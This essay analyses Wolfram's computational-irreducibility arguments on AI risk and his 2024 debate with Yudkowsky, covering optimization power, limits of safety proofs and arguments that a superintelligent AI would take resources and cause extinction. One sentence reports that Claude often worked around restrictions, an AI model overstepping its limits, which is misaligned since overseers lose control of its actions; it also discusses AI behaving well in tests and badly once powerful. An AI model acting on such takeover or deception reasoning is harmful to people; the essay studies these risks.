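A version of the premise does hold for matching pennies, however. Against any fixed program that chooses its moves without randomness, some other program wins every round by running a copy of the first to predict its next move and choosing the move that beats it, so no program of this kind can beat every opponent. The winner needs its opponent's code and enough time to run it before each move. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick and has a similar requirement. Wolfram's Turing machine example also requires more resources at some point, since among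 the machines of any given size that halt, one runs longest, and only a larger machine can outlast it. In both cases, the better program may be available only to someone with more information or computing resources. A leading AI could have more of both than its rivals.

A more serious gap is that a better program can exist without anyone finding it and running it. The size of the computational universe makes the search harder, and an AI that was already ahead might prevent others from searching.

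The argument fails in any case if an AI doesn't need to be best at everything. To defeat humans, it would only have to be better than us at whatever decides the conflict, such as planning, persuasion, breaking into computers or building weapons. Horses run faster than humans and dogs have a keener sense of smell, but people decide where horses and dogs may live. Similarly, a chess program can beat every human even if a stronger program is possible.

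The lack of a single winner wouldn't necessarily protect us. Several AIs could keep each other in check while all of them were far ahead of humans. No European power dominated its rivals in the seventeenth century, but Europeans still drove the dodo to extinction.

The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* applies irreducibility's limit on prediction to AIs as well as to humans, so even a very capable AI could not foresee everything and might make mistakes that people could exploit. But its opponents would face the same limit. A general who can forecast the weather ten days ahead has an advantage over one who can forecast it three days ahead, even if neither can forecast it a year ahead. An AI that found more pockets of reducibility than we do could have the same kind of advantage in many areas at once. Whether it would use that advantage against us depends on its goals.

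Wolfram acknowledges that the ecosystem might not come about in the shorter term. This caveat matters more than he suggests, because his argument sets no timescale. A program that could overtake the leading AI might go undiscovered in the computational universe for centuries, and the leading AI could destroy humanity in the meantime.

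## Goals, prediction and the 2024 debate with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI much smarter than humans to kill everyone. He and Wolfram argued about this for over four hours in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (11 November 2024).

According to the episode's description, Yudkowsky argued that AI threatens our existence because it is hard to align (give goals that fit human values) and because it may develop goals that nobody intended. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. They got to computational irreducibility after six minutes and returned to it after an hour and three quarters. In between, they discussed the worth of human consciousness, the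 nature of truth and quantum mechanics. The second half was mostly about goals, extinction and whether to explain AIs by their purposes or their mechanisms.

### What it means for an AI to want something

Zvi Mowshowitz skipped the debate but collected listeners' reactions in *AI #90: The Wall* (2024), an issue of a weekly newsletter. Relying on one listener's live notes, he wrote that Wolfram asked what it means for one thing to want another, and whether water wants to fall down. Another listener recalled Yudkowsky complaining towards the end that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram wanted to define "fire" first.

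One can explain a stream's path by gravity and pressure, or say that the water seeks the lowest point. If ascribing a goal to the water adds nothing to the explanation, perhaps ascribing one to an AI adds nothing either. That would fit Wolfram's view that purpose is a human way of describing things.

Yudkowsky doesn't need AIs to have desires in any deeper sense. His argument requires only that an AI steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed a way to measure this. One ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and then finds what share of them is at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power, which he expressed in bits:

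optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a robot's goal is to open a safe with a six-digit code. Only one of the million possible codes works. If the robot enters the right one, it has reached the best millionth of the outcomes and scores about 20 bits. If a thousand of the codes worked, it would score only about 10 bits for entering one of them.

The score depends on how outcomes are ranked, and anyone can invent a ranking after the event. If lightning strikes one tree in a forest of a million and we suppose that it wanted to hit that tree, it also scores 20 bits, but that supposition doesn't help us predict where lightning will strike in the next storm. For a chess engine, we can write down the ranking beforehand (a win, then a draw, then a loss), and it will fit game after game, whatever the opponent does. So Wolfram is right that people choose the description,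 but whether it predicts anything depends on how the system behaves.

Water's behavior looks more goal-directed than a hurricane's but less than a chess engine's. Behind a dam, water rises until it spills over the lowest part of the rim, which looks a little like finding another way round. But it only moves down the slope or pressure difference it meets at that moment, and it will never climb a ridge to reach a deeper valley beyond. A chess engine will give up its queen and be worse off for several moves to reach a checkmate later, and if the opponent blocks that line, it finds another. A hurricane gets its energy from warm seawater and dies out over land, but it doesn't turn back at the coast, so it lacks even water's apparent ability to find another way round.

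Steering therefore comes in degrees, which fits Wolfram's view that no sharp line separates minds from everything else. Yudkowsky can accept this, because a system can be dangerous even if no sharp line separates it from a river. Some of this behaviour has already appeared. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its AI, Claude, had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

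Computational irreducibility, the lack of any general shortcut for predicting what a system will do, seems to count against Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will kill us. If we can't work out what an AI will do, it is hard to see how anyone could know it will kill us. Wolfram warned at the start of his 2023 essay that any attempt to predict the history of AI faces this problem.

Yudkowsky addressed a similar problem in essays from 2008. A novice playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who always could would play at least as well as the champion, but the novice can predict who will win. In another of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without knowing which way the friend will turn at any junction.

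In Wolfram's terms, the champion's victory is a pocket of reducibility, a feature that one can predict without following every step. A strong player creates this pocket by avoiding losing moves, so that a huge variety of games end the same way.

To make such a prediction, one has to know what the player is trying to achieve and that the player is much better at it than the opponent. If two engines are equally strong, one has to let them play to find out the result, as with many of the small programs in Wolfram's later competition. Yudkowsky can assume that a future AI will be very strong, but nobody knows what its goals will be. He therefore can't infer extinction from strength alone, and also needs to show that nearly all the goals an AI might have would lead to it.

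Wolfram apparently also questioned whether humans and AIs would describe the world in the same way. According to one listener, he said that our idea of space depends on how fast we think, so a mind a million times faster might have a valid physics quite alien to ours. The same listener reported that he granted the AI would still look to us as if it obeyed our physics. That is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because we can tell in our own terms whether any people are left alive, however the AI would describe it.

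### Irreducibility and safety guarantees

Wolfram also argued in 2023 that no set of rules could guarantee that an AI would never do anything bad. His argument should worry people who hope to prove an AI safe at least as much as it worries people who forecast disaster.

In his July 2026 essay on bugs, Wolfram illustrates this point with tiny Turing machines that appear to add 1 to any number. A three-state machine gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6 but turns 7 into 9. It fails again at 15, 23 and every other number whose binary form ends in 111, because on those inputs its head makes extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits. A four-state machine is right for every input up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

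For every other constraint he tries, he also finds that some machines always satisfy it and others only seem to. One machine seems to produce only even numbers until it gives 9 for input 32. Another seems to use a modest amount of tape, but at input 42 it starts to fill more and more of it and never stops.

These machines are far simpler than any AI, so the essay extends his earlier point by showing that even a very simple program can pass a long series of tests and then fail. The result is also consistent with Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that an AI might behave well during testing and badly once it has real power. But the four-state machine does not search for input 63, whereas a goal-directed system of the kind he fears may use a gap it meets in its constraints and search for others.

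The essay also shows that guarantees are sometimes possible. Seventeen of the two-state machines add 1 correctly, and they fall into three classes. Wolfram produced a formal proof for each class, using mathematical induction to cover infinitely many inputs. He also argues that one cellular automaton correctly doubles the width of a block of cells. The pattern inside looks irregular, but its outer edge never moves outwards, so the pattern can't spread. The edge can't stop for good unless the pattern dies out, which the automaton's rule prevents. The edge therefore keeps moving inwards until only the right number of cells remains. He has no such argument for a similar automaton, although it worked correctly on every block up to 100,000 cells wide.

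So irreducibility doesn't prevent us from proving that a particular program is safe. But the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. Engineers can instead build programs whose important properties they can prove.

Wolfram doubts that this helps much. If we could foresee everything a program would do, he says, there would be no point in running it, and once there is something we can't foresee, there tends to be a lot. But we often know that a program will have the property we care about without knowing its output. For example, we don't need to know which name will come first to prove that a program will sort a list of names alphabetically. Wolfram acknowledges that useful programs often have a "spark of computational irreducibility inside" that stays sufficiently under control.

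Proving that today's AIs will never do anything bad is hard for reasons that have little to do with irreducibility. Wolfram points out that a program has a bug only relative to a specification, which is normally much simpler than the program. A specification can be as short as "add 1", but nobody has written one for "never do anything bad". Neural networks also contain billions of numbers set by training, which isn't designed to make proofs about them possible. Wolfram's 2023 conclusion is therefore right about current AIs, though the Turing machines show only part of the reason.

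This kind of uncertainty weakens the case for building an AI more powerful than humanity more than it weakens the case against. An opponent needs only a serious doubt, but anyone who proposes to build one needs good reason to think it will be safe, just as someone who wants to open a bridge to traffic needs good reason to think it will hold.

### Nature as a precedent

Even if Wolfram is right that a world full of AIs would be like nature, we wouldn't necessarily be safe in it. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and natural processes can cause extinction without having goals. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from the birds.

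According to a MIRI (2025) newsletter that covered the debate, Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were already heading for us. An asteroid is as natural as rain, so saying that AI resembles nature leaves open which of the two it resembles.

The long history of human survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any species that can look back on its history will find that it has survived so far. And the dangers humans have survived in nature, such as storms, droughts and diseases, have been around for a long time, while AIs, as Wolfram concedes, are new.

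### Equal computation and equal worth

Early in the debate the two men discussed whether it would matter if AIs succeeded us. According to live notes by someone who goes by Tenobrus, Wolfram ended that part by saying that caring about humanity seemed almost spiritual and unscientific. Tenobrus also reported him saying that if we simply let computation run, most of what it does won't interest humans, as in nature. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Wolfram might think human extinction good because computation is what matters, though he put it as a question. The notes don't establish that, because saying that most computation doesn't interest people doesn't imply that it would be fine for people to die out.

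The principle of computational equivalence is a poor reason to think the universe would lose nothing if AIs replaced us. Their computations would be as sophisticated as ours, but so are those of everything else above the threshold. On Wolfram's principle, a dead planet with a turbulent atmosphere computes at the same level as a planet with eight billion people on it. If worth depended on computational sophistication, it wouldn't matter if all those people died, as long as their planet's atmosphere stayed turbulent.

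Worth must depend on something else, such as whether anyone there can enjoy life or suffer. AIs might be able to as well, in which case a world of AIs could be a good one. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argued that a good outcome is far from automatic. A future civilisation that kept most human values but lost our dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating the one experience it judged best. In the debate, according to Tenobrus, Yudkowsky brought up the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its factories would perform plenty of sophisticated computation, but there might be nobody to benefit from it.

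Wolfram is right that no experiment can show that people matter. The same is true of computation, so science gives no reason to prefer the view that computation matters to the view that people do.

### From an arbitrary goal to extinction

A listener who wrote a long account of the conversation thought Wolfram was at his best late in it. Wolfram followed the idea that small accidents in training could leave an AI with at least one goal that nobody intended. He then asked whether a goal picked arbitrarily from all possible goals would on average be lethal. His intuition was that it wouldn't. He compared goals to mollusc shells, which come in nearly every shape that their way of growing allows, and each of which has some role in its surroundings. He told Yudkowsky that their intuitions differed and that he would like to see firmer calculations.

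Wolfram was right to press Yudkowsky for an exact scenario. Yudkowsky replied, according to Tenobrus, that it might come with GPT-7 or GPT-14, and argued that a system trained to predict text would develop goals of its own. The standard illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who want sex and sweet food, and who use contraception and artificial sweeteners. Training might likewise favour good predictions but produce an AI that wants something else. This is a reason to expect unintended goals, but it doesn't show that those goals would be deadly, which is what Wolfram had asked about.

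Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took up the missing step in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and that living humans are hardly ever the best use of either. They reject each reason they consider for why an AI might keep us. In their view, it wouldn't need us as workers or trading partners, because machines would soon do our work better than we do. If it wanted pets, it could make some that suited it better, much as people turned wolves into dogs. It probably wouldn't leave us alone either, because people could build a second AI to compete with it. Even if it didn't want to harm us, its power stations and factories could make the Earth too hot to live on.

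In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave us the Earth just because space contains so much other matter and energy. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had roughly $170 billion. The same share of his fortune would be about $77, and Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he could easily afford it.

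Wolfram's shell example is a weak reply to this argument, because a mollusc with an odd shell can't remake the sea to suit itself. Humans can change their surroundings far more, and have driven many species to extinction while pursuing ordinary goals such as growing food.

But the argument depends on two assumptions that one can reasonably question. The first is that at least one of the AI's goals is open-ended, so that more matter and energy always help. An AI that wanted only to win a single game of chess would have little use for more resources once the game ended. Yudkowsky's side can reply that one open-ended goal among a hundred is enough. The second assumption is that the AI hardly cares about us. If sparing the Earth means giving up half a billionth of the Sun's light, even a very slight concern for people might lead it to spare us, and Arnault does give some of his money away. But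 as the example of the dogs suggests, an AI with a slight concern for people might not want to keep us as we are.

An average over all possible goals may also be the wrong thing to consider, because training doesn't choose goals at random. An AI trained on billions of pages of human writing may have picked up some concern for people, along with the drive to win that Wolfram worries about. This is a better reason for hope than irreducibility, which has no bearing on what an AI cares about. Nobody yet knows how to measure how much of that concern would survive in an AI far more capable than us.

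### How the debate ended

MIRI reported that Wolfram said at the end of the conversation that he was not yet convinced AI would cause extinction, but that he could be convinced. The New Savanna blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) called the conversation long and rambling but much better than its author had expected, because the two worked hard to understand each other and succeeded by the fourth hour.

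Many listeners complained that Wolfram hadn't read the basic arguments beforehand and spent hours on side issues. One viewer defended him, saying that he picks apart even claims he is inclined to accept, because he considers this a scientist's duty. Yudkowsky said afterwards that it was a fine conversation and that he was glad to have explained what it means to say that something is trying for a goal. He added that he would like to have another conversation with a scientist who takes for granted the importance of asking whether everyone on Earth is about to die.

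One listener, impressed by Wolfram's willingness to think aloud, gave a 20 per cent chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose frontier AI research within 18 months. That period ended in May 2026. The essays on AI that Wolfram published between the debate and September 2026 cover topics such as larger brains, competing programs, bugs and the future of mathematics, and none of their titles mentions extinction.
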